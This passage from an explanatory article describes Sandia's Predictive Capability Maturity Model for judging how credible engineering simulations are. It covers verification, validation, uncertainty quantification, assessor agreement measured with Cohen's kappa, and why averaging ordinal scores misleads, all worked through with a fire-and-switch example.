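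| Solution verification | Judgment only; unknown or large numerical errors | Qualitative estimates of numerical error; analysts check their own inputs and outputs | Small numerical errors, by quantitative estimate, in some outputs; independent check of inputs and outputs | Small numerical errors in all important outputs; independent analysts reproduce important runs |
| Model validation | Judgment only; few or no comparisons with experiment | Quantified accuracy for less relevant outputs; large or unknown experimental uncertainty | Quantified accuracy for some key outputs; well-known uncertainty in most simple experiments but not in complex ones | Quantified accuracy for all important outputs in directly relevant conditions; well-known uncertainty in all experiments |
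| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | Judgment only; runs with fixed inputs | Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty mixed together; informal sensitivity studies; many strong assumptions | The two kinds kept apart; quantitative sensitivity analysis for most parameters; some strong assumptions | Comprehensive treatment of both kinds; sensitivity analysis of parameters and models; no significant assumptions |

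### Geometry and physics

*Representation and geometric fidelity* concerns which features of the real system the model leaves out or simplifies. At level 0, the analyst might draw the switch housing as a sealed box with walls of equal thickness. At level 1, she gives the steel shell, the foam and the switch their real dimensions. At level 2, she adds the bolts and the cable hole. She also adds the dent from the crash, because the full description of this level includes important defects from wear or damage. At level 3, she includes the narrow gap under the lid, through which hot gas might reach the foam.

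Such detail has become much easier to compute. Pilch showed structural models at Sandia that grew in about ten years from 200 unknowns to more than ten million. Which details matter still depends on the physics. For example, Oberkampf and colleagues say that a change of material along a missile's surface matters for its vibration but perhaps not for the airflow around it. They also observe that damaged systems can have complex and uncertain shapes. The engineer's accident has not happened yet, so there is no "as built" dent to copy. Level 3 would presumably require a range of plausible dents, though the descriptor does not mention one.

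*Physics and material model fidelity* concerns how fundamental the equations are and how much the analyst has calibrated them by adjusting their parameters until the results match data. A fully empirical model is only a curve fitted to measurements, so there is no reason to trust it outside their range. A semi-empirical model obeys laws such as the conservation of energy but depends heavily on calibrated parameters. A physics-based model solves the equations for those laws in fine detail.

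Pilch's slides give an example of low fidelity. Analysts ran a blast test on a structure, adjusted two overall parameters for stiffness and damping until the model matched the test results, and then predicted the response to other blasts. He called such parameters "knobs that act as surrogates for missing or unknown physics". In the improved version, the analysts modelled the foam and the joints separately and checked each model against its own experiments.

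*Separate effects tests* isolate one process or part, while *integral effects tests* involve all or most of the system, with its processes acting together. If two models agree equally well with experiment, Oberkampf and colleagues credit more predictive capability to the one calibrated on separate effects tests. In the switch example, suppose the analyst tunes the foam's conductivity until the model matches a whole burn in the test pit. If the model underestimates the heat from the flames, the tuning will compensate by making the conductivity too high, and that compensation will fail in a different fire. A conductivity measured on a foam sample does not contain this error.

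Coupling is the other part of this element. With one-way coupling, the fire heats the housing and the heat chars the foam. With two-way coupling, gas from the charring foam also leaks out, burns and makes the fire hotter.

To decide which processes are important, Oberkampf and colleagues refer to the *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table* (PIRT), in which experts list the physical effects that matter for an application and rank them by importance. Pilch gives a small example that also grades how well the work covers each effect (H, M and L stand for high, medium and low):

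| Phenomenon | Importance | Physical model | Code | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | H | H | M | L |
| P2 | M | M | L | L |
| P3 | L | L | L | L |

He reports a gap of 5 and a completeness of 0.44. Both numbers follow if each grade of shortfall counts as one point. P1 falls short by one grade for the code and by two for validation, and P2 falls short by one grade for each, for a total of 5. If every entry had been low, the total would have been 9, so the completeness is 1 − 5/9 = 0.44. This calculation treats the grades as evenly spaced, so the 0.44 is a rough guide at best. An assessor of the fire model can use the PIRT to determine whether the burning gas belongs among the "important processes" of level 2.

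### The two verification elements

*Code verification* checks whether programming errors, weak algorithms or careless software practice have corrupted the results. A program can reach level 1 with version control, regular tests and a few comparisons with known answers. Level 2 also requires testers to measure the *observed order of convergence*, the rate at which the error actually shrinks as the mesh gets finer.

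On a mesh with cells of size h, the error E of a well-behaved method is roughly

E ≈ C × h^p

where p is the order and C is a constant for the problem. Dividing the error on a coarse mesh by the error on a fine one removes C, and taking logarithms gives

p = ln(E coarse / E fine) / ln(h coarse / h fine)

Suppose the fire program should be second order. Testers run a heat problem with an exact solution and find an error of 0.80 °C with 4 mm cells and 0.21 °C with 2 mm cells. The observed order is ln(0.80/0.21)/ln(2) = 1.93, close to the expected 2. If the error with 2 mm cells were 0.42 °C, the observed order would be only 0.93, and the testers would have to look for the cause. Giunta shows a plot from a thermal problem in which the error fell as h² for one version of a code and only as h for another. Making the cells a tenth of the size would cut the error by a factor of 100 in the first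 version and 10 in the second.

These tests need an exact solution, or a very accurate one. Oberkampf and colleagues regard manufactured solutions, such as the made-up temperature field described earlier, and analytical solutions as the most rigorous benchmarks. Another program's output is a poor substitute. Pilch shows that the first program's error is at most the difference between the two programs' results plus the second program's error. If two fire programs agree to within 2 °C but the second is wrong by 15 °C, the first may be wrong by as much as 17 °C. Pilch also asks why, if somebody has properly verified the second program, the first shouldn't go through the same tests.

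Level 3 extends the tests to all important features, including two-way coupling. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of features. In Pilch's example, tests of single features cover eight of a code's ten features, or 80%. Three larger tests use four, two and four features together. Four features can form 15 combinations (counting each one alone), and two can form 3, so these tests cover 15 + 3 + 15 = 33 combinations. Ten features can form 1,023, so the coverage is about 3%. Most of the other combinations would probably never occur in a simulation of a fire, so 3% is less alarming than it looks, but the grade depends on someone's judgment of which combinations are important.

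For *solution verification*, the question is whether numerical errors or human mistakes have corrupted a particular run. To extrapolate from her two results, 126 °C and 138 °C, the analyst had to assume that the method was second order. A third mesh, with cells half the size again, lets her check:

p = ln((medium − coarse) / (fine − medium)) / ln(2)

If the third run gives 142 °C, then p = ln(12/4)/ln(2) = 1.58, and the estimate of the settled value becomes 142 + 4/(2^1.58 − 1) = 144 °C, up from 142 °C with two meshes. The finest result then has a numerical error of about 2 °C and lies 8 °C below the switch's limit. The assessor decides whether 2 °C counts as "small". The published version is stricter than the 2006 draft, which required only an estimate of the errors for the third grade. The analyst would also need a colleague with some independence to check her inputs and outputs.

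A third mesh can take a lot of computing time, because halving the cell size in three dimensions multiplies the number of cells by eight. A team that models every bolt and gap may not have enough computing time for the runs that would reveal its numerical errors. Pilch headed one of his slides with the remark that solution verification on high-fidelity models is hard. Solver settings also need checking. He lists six for a thermal model of burning foam, each at five degrees of refinement, with the smallest time step going from 0.5 down to 0.01.

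At level 3, independent analysts repeat the important simulations with the same software. If they looked up the data themselves, they would probably notice that the weekend model's conductivity was copied from the wrong line of a handbook, but they would reproduce the mistake if they only reran the original input file.

The higher levels of this element require smaller errors. Oberkampf and colleagues argue that this does not contradict the principle that the PCMM grades maturity and not accuracy, because the accuracy involved here is of a different kind. A small numerical error means only that the output faithfully represents the equations, which may still be wrong.

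### Validation and uncertainty

For *model validation*, assessors ask how carefully the team has compared predictions with measurements at each tier of a *validation hierarchy*. Pilch's hierarchy for foam in a fire starts with the foam's chemistry and the rate at which it recedes, continues with mock-ups and real subsystems, and ends with a test of the full system. Each tier is more complex than the one before it and has fewer tests.

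One of his comparisons concerns foam in a steel enclosure at 500 to 1,100 °C. The analysts took the logarithm of the ratio of each measured value to its prediction, and found a mean of 0.094 and a standard deviation of 0.216. So the measurements were about 10% above the predictions on average, and typically scattered around that average by a factor of 1.24 either way. A team can report such a mismatch and still get a high grade, because the higher levels of this element do not require closer agreement.

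Level 3 requires an extensive set of both separate and integral tests, and the integral tests must closely resemble the application in their hardware, conditions and coupled physics. According to the detailed description, some predictions of the separate tests and most predictions of the integral tests should also be *blind*, made before the predictor has seen the measured result. This prevents an analyst from adjusting the model, even unconsciously, until it fits. The summary table that assessors are likely to use omits the requirement for blind prediction.

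The top validation grade requires many tests of the complete system, but the scheme grew out of work in which such tests are scarce. Pilch's version of March 2007 even listed a full-system test among the requirements. The engineer could approach level 3 by burning a few dented housings. For accidents that nobody can stage, a decision that rests mainly on simulation calls for level 3 in principle, but the required experiments may be impossible. Oberkampf and colleagues don't discuss this problem. An honest assessment would show a permanent gap in the validation row, and the decision maker would have to weigh it.

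The last element, *uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis*, concerns how thoroughly the team has accounted for what it does not know. At level 0, the analyst runs the fire with one foam conductivity and perhaps tries another. At level 1, she reports the single figure of 5 overheated switches in 100 fires, which mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. At level 2, she separates them and reports the range from 1 to 9 in 100.

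Two examples of strong assumptions in the report are that inputs follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and that they vary independently. Assuming independence can change the answer considerably. Suppose the best estimate of the peak temperature is 138 °C, and wind and fuel supply each contribute a standard deviation of 6 °C. If they are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(6² + 6²) = 8.5 °C, and about 8% of fires exceed 150 °C. If strong wind always comes with a large fuel supply, the standard deviations add up to 12 °C and the share doubles to 16%.

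The analyst must also estimate the error from running a limited number of simulations. If the switch really overheats in 1 fire out of 100, a set of 100 random runs has a 37% chance of containing no overheating. Pilch illustrates this effect by repeating an analysis with two different random seeds.

Sensitivity analysis can also show which uncertain inputs contribute most to the uncertainty of the result, which helps a project choose its next experiment. An input with a strong effect needs no further measurement if its value is already well known. At level 3 the team must extend the analysis to the form of the model, for example by comparing the results with those of a competing model of charring foam, because a parameter study cannot reveal that an equation lacks a term.

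### Fractional scores and a cap

Oberkampf and colleagues want each element scored by people who know it in detail, though they accept a project manager who knows all six well enough. They want the score to describe the present state of the work, not a state that the team has nearly reached or one that would "look good" in a programme review. The people who know an element best are often those who did the work, so they are probably tempted to score it too high.

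Assessors in early trials often found that a team met only some of the descriptors at a level, so Oberkampf and colleagues allow scores in tenths. An element that meets all the descriptors at level 1 and half of those at level 2 gets 1.5. They give no rule for weighting the descriptors. Suppose the analyst has satisfied level 1 for solution verification and has shown that her numerical errors are small, but nobody has checked her inputs or reviewed her work. She meets one of the three descriptors at level 2, so she would get 1.3 if the descriptors counted equally. An assessor who thinks the error estimate is the hardest and most important part might give her 1.7, so the scores are less precise than the decimals make them look.

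One rule limits the scores. Neither validation nor uncertainty quantification may score more than two levels above the lower of the two verification scores:

highest permitted score = min(code verification, solution verification) + 2

Assessors have to score the verification elements first, because a comparison with experiment tests the physics only if the code and inputs are correct and the numerical error is small. Oberkampf and colleagues have found that these assumptions "are commonly unfounded".

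In view of that experience the rule is surprisingly lenient. The scale ends at 3, so the cap has an effect only when it is below 3, and that happens only when the lower verification score is below 1:

| Lower verification score | Cap on validation and uncertainty quantification | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Rules out scores above 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | Rules out scores above 2.5 |
| 1 | 3 | None |
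| 2 | 4 | None |

A team at level 1 for solution verification has only a qualitative idea of its numerical errors and has checked its own inputs, yet it may score 3 for validation. A team at level 0, whose numerical errors are unknown or large, may still score 2, a level suited to high-consequence systems. Its simulation might match the test-pit burns only because two errors happened to cancel, as in the weekend model. A cap of one level would limit the validation score whenever the lower verification score was below 2. Oberkampf and colleagues do not explain why they chose a cap of two levels.

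### Assessed scores against required scores

After the assessment, a project team can go through the same table again, treating the descriptors as requirements and choosing the appropriate level of each element for the intended use. Oberkampf and colleagues insist on this order because assessors are more objective when they ignore what the project needs. In their example, the assessed scores are [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0] and the required scores are [2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3]. Each assessed score is colored green if it meets or exceeds the requirement, yellow if it falls short by up to one level, pink by up to two and red by up to three.

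| Element | Assessed | Required | Gap | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yellow |
| Physics and material model fidelity | 2 | 2 | 0 | Green |
| Code verification | 1 | 1 | 0 | Green |
| Solution verification | 0 | 2 | 2 | Pink |
| Model validation | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yellow |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | 0 | 3 | 3 | Red |

This team has good physics but doesn't know how large its numerical errors are. Putting all the money into the red row would raise it only to 2 while solution verification stayed at 0, because of the cap. The team must raise solution verification to at least 1 to reach the 3 that the project requires for uncertainty. The colours are also a poor guide to cost. Oberkampf and colleagues note that costs rise significantly at higher levels. A yellow gap in validation may need a new series of burns, while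 the pink gap needs only computer time.

The model includes no procedure for deriving the required scores. In the example they run from 1 to 3 without explanation, although one might expect the same level in every row if they depended only on the consequence of failure and the reliance on simulation. The required scores have to be negotiated, which the authors found difficult but useful because it made the developers of a simulation talk to the engineers who would use it. This was particularly important when those engineers were not paying for the work. Comparing the required scores with the assessed ones can also expose conflicting schedules. One of the most common and damaging problems in Sandia's programme was that the people running simulations and the people running experiments had separate timetables.

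The report gives no figures from these early trials and does not say whether two assessors of the same project reached the same scores. It recommends against merging the six scores into one, but if managers insist on a single score, it recommends showing the minimum, average and maximum together.

According to the abstract, the PCMM does not assess whether the modelling effort, the accuracy of the predictions or the performance of the engineered system satisfies the application's requirements. A project can judge the modelling effort by comparing assessed and required scores as above, but judging the other two takes information that is not in the table. Even if every row for the switch were green, the engineer would still have to compare the predicted peak of 144 °C, and the usual error of such predictions, with the limit of 150 °C. Oberkampf and colleagues add that managers weigh the technical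 evidence against other matters, such as legal liability and future business, which are often much harder to estimate.

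## Expert judgment in Sandia's later versions and trial assessments

An assessor who uses the 2007 table still has to decide whether a numerical error of 2 °C is "small" and which processes in a fire are "important". Kelly, Rider and colleagues at Sandia write in *I Don't Wanna Grow Up...Stuck at Predictive Capability Maturity Model Level Zero* that the PCMM does not replace expert judgment but helps to put it into context. A decision maker can rely on such judgments only if another competent assessor would have made roughly the same ones. By 2013 Hills and colleagues doubted that assessors at Sandia would agree this closely, because teams differed considerably in how they read the requirements, how rigorously they worked and what they thought the exercise was for.

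### Three revisions between 2008 and 2013

Pilch began the second generation of the PCMM in 2008 but never published it. He kept the six elements and divided them into 25 sub-elements, each with its own score. Under the 2007 table, the analyst in the switch example could get 1.3 or 1.7 for solution verification. With separate scores for the sub-elements, a reader can see which work is missing. Under their 2013 wording, she would probably get at least a 2 for her estimate of the numerical error, a 1 for her input files, which only she has inspected, and a 0 for technical review.

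In the third generation, from 2011, Pilch and several co-authors defined maturity by the quality of the evidence that a team had dealt with each item. The analyst would presumably need evidence that she had inspected the input files, such as a dated checklist, and the assessor would judge how convincing it was. Dean Dobranich, a Sandia analyst, independently built a spreadsheet for these assessments, and the teams that used it liked it.

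The results still varied. In some projects one analyst quickly filled in the table alone, while in others analysts, code developers and experimentalists agreed on the scores over a series of meetings. Even specialists could read some descriptors in several ways. Participants' reactions ranged from gratitude for what they had learned to "this was a waste of my time, my customer trusts me". Those who had worked in teams were generally more positive. The assessments mainly led team members to talk to each other more. The results reached the customer or changed a programme in only a few areas.

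Hills and colleagues, five Sandia specialists with experience of earlier assessments, first planned to improve only the procedure and keep the 2011 wording. They soon found the wording too unclear to test any procedure with, so they wrote a fourth generation of the PCMM, consulting some of the model's most vocal critics at the laboratory.

### The elicitation procedure

The fourth generation has a set procedure for *elicitation*, the structured collection of expert judgments. It begins with preconditions, which Hills and colleagues call gatekeepers. The team must define the intended use, the customer and the customer's requirements. The program must be able to run problems like the intended one on the available computers, and somebody must have compared its results with physical data at least once. Otherwise, they argue, an assessment would waste everyone's time, because nobody would know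 enough about the simulation to grade it.

The team also needs a PIRT, the experts' ranking of the physical effects that matter. Rider and colleagues describe one for a project that simulated a punch breaking through a metal plate. The experts listed six phenomena and rated five as highly important. They marked two of the five red because validation was poor: the tearing of the metal, and the assumption that the plate did not slip in its clamps. After several tests, experimentalists examined the clamps and concluded that the plate was not slipping. The team then lowered the importance of this assumption from high to low, which turned its mark from red to green even though its validation grade stayed low. The change was reasonable because it rested on a physical inspection. But it also shows that experts can close a gap by lowering a phenomenon's importance rather than improving its validation,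 so a reviewer should ask for the reasons behind each ranking.

The assessment team must include at least one customer, analyst, developer and experimentalist, together with a specialist in the PCMM. Sandia trained a pool of these specialists in six sessions, nine hours in all. The team then works through six steps:

1. It checks the preconditions.
2. It holds a first meeting to go through the procedure and the spreadsheet.
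3. It selects the elements that are relevant to the customer's needs.
4. Each member separately scores the elements that he or she knows about.
5. The members meet, compare their scores and try to agree. If they can't, they record the range.
6. They meet once more to discuss what the assessment should change and what they learned from it.

Suppose the analyst in the switch example gives validation a 2 because she compared her predictions with every burn in the test pit. The technician who ran the burns gives it a 1 because he knows that several temperature sensors came loose. An analyst working alone would have entered 2. In the team's meeting, she may learn about the sensors and lower her score. If she still disagrees, the engineer will see a score of "1 to 2" and can ask why.

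### The four trials

Hills and colleagues settled on these steps only after testing an earlier version of the procedure, with a revised table of six elements, on four Sandia projects. The numbers of people include customers or other stakeholders and PCMM specialists.

| Project | People | Meetings | What the team reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| B61 captive carry (a nuclear bomb while an aircraft carries it) | 6 | One introduction, one assessment, plus individual conversations | A gap in the planned validation tests; poor documentation |
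| Thermal-mechanical safety (a whole weapon system in events such as fires) | 8 | One introduction, one assessment | Widely scattered scores; no organised store of evidence |
| QASPR (a transistor in a hostile environment, simulated with two codes) | 11 | One introduction, one assessment, one follow-up | A need for more formal checks of input and output files |
| Neutron tube | 9 | One introduction, two assessments | The exercise makes no sense without the customer |

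The QASPR (Qualification Alternatives to the Sandia Pulsed Reactor) team had a lot of experience with the PCMM, and the other three teams had a moderate amount.

The teams saw value in the process. The B61 team called it a high-quality project review and said it had forced them to think about important uncertainties. But both the B61 and neutron tube teams called the PCMM "Too complicated, too subjective". The B61 team could not see how each sub-element was connected to credibility. They also thought the scale was too coarse at the bottom, asking, "Does 0 mean nothing done, or nothing worthwhile?" They found the scores very discouraging. The neutron tube team thought the PCMM cost too much to apply everywhere.

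When several members of the thermal-mechanical team scored the same sub-element, they found "relatively large scatter" in their scores. They settled their differences ad hoc, which they attributed to team dynamics, the large number of sub-elements, or both. A consensus score reached this way may partly reflect who argued most confidently or how late in the meeting the item came up.

Another difficulty was that some customers did not want to say which levels they required and left the choice to the simulation experts. When experts set the standard for their own work, the customer learns much less from comparing the assessed scores with the required ones.

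After the trials, Hills and colleagues added an element for how well the team understands the customer's needs and two for the quality of experimental data. They also rearranged the elements for physics and validation. The final version has nine elements and 39 sub-elements, with 156 descriptors compared with 24 in the 2007 table. A team may leave out those that do not matter to its customer, but adding so many is still a strange response to complaints about complexity. Hills and colleagues recommended freezing the final version for several years, although it had not been through trials of its own. They had good reason to stop changing it, because the B61 team reported that constant changes had hurt adoption.

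They also considered an element for the analyst's training and experience, like the one in NASA's interim standard, but left it out for the time being as "too hot to handle." Without it, the engineer has no score for whether the analyst running her fire simulation has simulated fires before.

### Why assessors disagree

Vague descriptors are the most obvious cause. In the 2013 spreadsheet, extra columns next to each descriptor explain what has to change to reach the next level and which evidence is relevant. Some descriptors became very clear, such as those for input files, where level 1 means that the analyst inspected them, level 2 that somebody else did, and level 3 that an independent team inspected them formally. Others still depend on the reader's judgment. Level 3 for geometry requires all "major features" and most "minor features", and the assessment team defines "all" and "most".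 The level 0 descriptor for one uncertainty sub-element is "Impact reported for uncertainty characterization", which is presumably missing the word "no".

It is unclear how much the new wording helped. The neutron tube team still found some of it ambiguous, and the QASPR team had particular trouble with the section on uncertainty. Both teams used an intermediate version, and Hills and colleagues did not measure disagreement before and after the rewriting.

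Two assessors who interpret a descriptor the same way may still look at different evidence. For the test-pit burns, one might read a summary memo and the other the raw temperature records, and only the second would notice the loose sensors. The 2011 shift to evidence and the columns added in 2013 were meant to help with this, but listing the right kind of evidence does not ensure that assessors see the same documents. The thermal-mechanical team did not manage to organise its evidence during the trial and asked for a formal repository.

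Hills and colleagues used mixed teams and independent review to try to solve the problem of assessors scoring their own work. Nearly every element has a sub-element for technical review, scored by the same rule throughout. A review by the project's or assessment's own team earns level 1, an external review earns level 2, and an external review with certification earns level 3. This clears up the confusion in the 2007 report over who has to review work at level 2. But an external review raises the score for only that one sub-element, and the team still scores all the others. In the QASPR trial, the leaders of the two codes were asked to assess every element for their own code. In the neutron tube trial, the project leader was also a developer of the code. None of the trials had a second, independent team to check whether the mixed teams' scores were biased.

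### Removing the word "maturity"

Teams also felt pressure to reach a particular score. Because the heading "Maturity Level 2" came with a note about high-consequence systems, many people at Sandia seem to have followed an unwritten rule that a simulation needed a score of 2 to support nuclear weapons work. Hills and colleagues say the rule is wrong because simulations with lower scores often give decision makers very useful information. For instance, if the switch simulation scored 1 for uncertainty, the engineer could still use it to decide which damaged housing to burn first.

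The Sandia team therefore shortened the headings to "Level 0" through "Level 3" and removed the notes about consequences. "Maturity level" sounded like a grade, and they wanted people to treat the levels as categories. They called this a large change in philosophy, and the panel that reviewed the project questioned the change.

The new headings probably had a limited effect. The levels still run from less to more rigorous work, and teams still compare them with targets. The B61 team complained about the "grading scale" even though its spreadsheet had the new headings. Also in 2013, Kelly and colleagues wrote that the PCMM ensures each technical area is "examined, graded". One drawback of the change is that a decision maker who sees only "Level 2" no longer has any hint of which uses it suits.

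Treating the PCMM as a planning aid may relieve the pressure to inflate scores more effectively. Rider and colleagues came to see it more as a tool for communication and planning than for assessment. In their approach, the people involved decide whether to close each gap or accept it by lowering the requirement. In the plate project, they set a target of 2 for every element, and solution verification and validation fell short. A team that can openly accept a gap has less reason to inflate its score, though it may be tempted to lower the requirement too easily.

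### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Hills and colleagues want assessments to be consistent, meaning roughly that the same procedure leads to the same results. Researchers who study assessments of software organisations have measured something close to this. Two assessors look at the same evidence, score it separately and then compare their scores. The share of identical scores is a poor measure by itself, because some scores would match even if both assessors were guessing. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

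κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of items on which the assessors agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each assessor uses each level. Kappa is 1 when they agree on every item and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Suppose the analyst and an outside specialist each score 20 sub-elements of the switch simulation, and neither awards a 3:

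| | Outsider: 0 | Outsider: 1 | Outsider: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst: 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Analyst: 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Analyst: 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |

They agree on 3 + 5 + 4 = 12 sub-elements, so P_o = 12/20 = 0.60. The analyst gives a 0 to 4 of the 20 and the outsider to 5 of the 20, so by chance both would give a 0 in 4/20 × 5/20 = 0.05 of cases. The corresponding figures are 8/20 × 10/20 = 0.20 for level 1 and 8/20 × 5/20 = 0.10 for level 2. Adding them gives P_e = 0.35, and therefore

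κ = (0.60 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.38

A common scale by Landis and Koch labels kappa values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch concede that these limits are arbitrary, as El Emam (1998) points out in *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies*. The table also shows the direction of the disagreements, which kappa does not measure. The analyst gave the higher score in six of the eight, so she may be judging her own work too kindly.

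Kappa in this form also counts a 0 against a 2 as equal to a 1 against a 2, and it can be very low even when the assessors hardly differ. Suppose both give a 1 to 18 of the 20 sub-elements, and each gives a 0 to a different one of the remaining two and a 1 to the other. They agree 90% of the time, but because both use level 1 almost everywhere, chance would produce 90.5% agreement, and kappa is −0.05. Anyone who reports kappa for a simulation with nearly uniform scores should therefore show the full table too.

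El Emam, Briand and Smith measured how well assessors agreed at a British aircraft manufacturer in 1996 (*Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*). SPICE was the project that developed the ISO/IEC 15504 standard. The department they studied wrote software for rigs that test an aircraft's electronics before installation. For each process, one assessor from the company and one from outside interviewed a staff member together, then rated the practices separately on a four-point scale, from "not adequate" to "fully adequate", before discussing them. The internal assessors had taken a five-day course the week before.

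The assessors rated 15 processes in this way, some of them more than once. Agreement on six of the 15 fell below the study's minimum standard. In three of those six, either the internal or the external assessor was systematically biased. These assessors were experienced, had a published rating scale and heard the same answers. A Sandia team with a new spreadsheet and nine hours of training for its specialist could easily do worse.

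Later, El Emam combined four such studies, which together had 75 sets of ratings. He dropped four sets because all their ratings fell into one cell, which makes kappa impossible to compute, and a fifth because one assessor was extremely biased. He divided the remaining 70 kappa values into quarters so that future assessors could compare their agreement with others'. An assessment in the top quarter is more reliable than most but may still not be reliable enough for awarding a contract.

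In all four studies the assessors used the same interviews and documents. Kappa therefore measured differences in how they rated the evidence, but not in what evidence they would have looked for on their own. El Emam explains that separate interviews would cost much more, and that staff might learn the "right" answers during the first interview.

Hills and colleagues give no kappa or similar measure of agreement between scorers for the simulation scores in the four trials. The closest they come is the thermal-mechanical team's remark about scatter. Measuring agreement would take little extra work under their procedure, because team members already score separately before they meet. Those first scores would have to be kept, and at least two people would have to score each sub-element. The results would need careful interpretation, because the team includes an analyst and an experimentalist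 who know different things, and a disagreement between them may be useful information rather than an error.

### Sandia's Credibility Framework software

Sandia has since built software to replace the spreadsheets. Orient, Clay and Verstraete (2020), in *A Framework for End-to-End Computation Simulation Credibility Workflow*, describe the problems it was meant to address. Teams kept their assessments in several spreadsheets, the evidence might be "hearsay", and final reviewers could spend considerable time collecting it. Orient had been the PCMM specialist in the thermal-mechanical trial, and its team had asked for a proper store of evidence seven years earlier.

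In the new software, called the Credibility Framework, a user attaches files to each sub-element, and a reviewer can open them from the same screen. In the switch example, the outside specialist could click on the validation score and find the sensor records. The software also records the role of whoever supplied the evidence or score, such as analyst or customer, so a reader can tell when developers have graded their own code. It can save an assessment at several points in a project, so a reader can see whether the scores are rising.

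Later versions kept only some of the 2013 redesign. Beghini and Mullins (2019), in *V&V Credibility*, still treat a PIRT as a prerequisite. But the 2020 slides again list "maturity levels" as a component of the PCMM, and their example has six elements and 27 sub-elements, without the separate elements for customer needs and experimental data. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility Framework (CF) v.1.0*, users who cannot program can adapt the PIRT and the PCMM through simple Excel files. One arrangement on the slides replaces levels 0 to 3 with low, medium and high. This flexibility may persuade more organisations to use the software, but it makes their scores harder to compare.

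By 2020 some high-consequence programmes had begun to use the software, but Orient and colleagues named lack of adoption as its main risk. Sandia later released it as open source. The software can average the scores of several assessors. This is convenient, but it hides the disagreements that the 2013 procedure was meant to record. If the analyst gives validation a 3 and the technician gives it a 1, the average is 2, the same as if both had given it a 2.

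## Combining scores across elements, subsystems and coupled models

A manager who oversees dozens of simulations has little time to read a table of scores for each, so someone eventually asks for a single number. Oberkampf and colleagues describe two such requests. In the first, a manager wants one score for a system made up of several subsystems, each with six scores. In the second, an organisation wants one score for a collection of systems with different designs.

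Oberkampf and colleagues strongly recommend refusing both. The levels within one element have a clear order, but the elements have none, and nobody can say how much good geometry makes up for poor validation. They compare averaging the six scores to averaging the strength of the links in a chain. If three links can each hold 10 tonnes and the fourth can hold 2, the average is 8 tonnes, but the chain can hold only 2.

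They also admit that the pressure to condense information for decision makers can be irresistible. For those cases they recommend always giving three numbers together: the minimum, the average and the maximum. Their example has four subsystems:

| Element | Subsystem 1 | Subsystem 2 | Subsystem 3 | Subsystem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Physics and material model fidelity | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
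| Code verification | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Solution verification | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Model validation | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The columns add up to 5, 4.5, 7.5 and 8.5, and their total of 25.5 divided by 24 scores gives an average of 1.06. The minimum, average and maximum are therefore reported as [0.0, 1.1, 2.0]. The zero is meant to prompt the decision maker to ask what is wrong. Oberkampf and colleagues report that a wide range of scores was common when they first used the model.

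The decision maker still has to go back to the table to find the zeros, which are in solution verification for subsystem 1 and in code verification and uncertainty quantification for subsystem 2. The three numbers also don't show that these teams have built detailed models without checking the computation very well. In the table, no subsystem scores above 1 for either kind of verification, while all four score at least 1 for geometry and physics.

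The minimum also becomes less informative as the system grows. If each score independently has a 10% chance of being 0, a table of six scores has a 47% chance of containing at least one 0, and a set of four such tables has a 92% chance. With dozens of subsystems, the minimum would almost always be 0.

### Why averages of levels mislead

The average has a more basic problem. Because the levels are ordinal, any other increasing numbers would serve as well as 0 to 3. Suppose project A scores 2 on all six elements, and project B scores [3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 0]. An organisation could keep the usual digits or replace them with 0, 1, 4 and 9:

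| Numbers for the four levels | Average of A | Average of B | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 | 1.83 | A |
| 0, 1, 4, 9 | 4.00 | 4.83 | B |

The evidence in the two projects is the same in both rows, but the ranking changes. Someone could defend the second set of numbers by pointing out that the higher levels cost much more to reach. Someone else could defend the first because it is simple. Neither has measured the distance between the levels, so neither can show that the other is wrong. (Using 0, 2, 4 and 6, as Pilch did in early 2007, would change nothing, because the levels would still be evenly spaced.)

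A reader can check whether a ranking depends on the numbering by sorting each project's scores from highest to lowest and comparing them place by place. If one project's score is never lower than the other's, its average is at least as high under every numbering. Here B scores higher in the first three places and A in the last three, so which project has the higher average depends on the numbering.

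The minimum and maximum don't have this problem. However the levels are numbered, A's lowest element is at the third of the four levels and B's is at the bottom. But comparing elements still assumes that a 1 for geometry is about as bad as a 1 for validation. The PCMM gives some support for this assumption, since each level has a general meaning across all six elements, but nobody has tested the assumption.

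### The weakest element

NASA's permanent standard for simulations, issued in July 2008, required assessors to grade eight factors, justify each grade in writing and combine the grades into a single overall score. Suppose the overall score is the lowest grade, just as a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Then renumbering the levels in the same order can't reverse a ranking, and a team can't make up for missing validation with excellent documentation. But a simulation with seven excellent factors and one poor one gets the same score as a simulation with eight poor ones, so a team could improve seven factors without raising its score. A manager who sees only the overall score also wouldn't know which factor to fix.

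The comparison with a chain is also imperfect because every link of a chain carries the full load, whereas a weak element may hardly matter for a particular decision. Suppose the analyst in the switch example has left out the bolts and therefore scores 1 for geometry. If the bolts conduct almost no heat to the switch, the omission is harmless, but the weakest-element rule would still give the whole simulation a score of 1.

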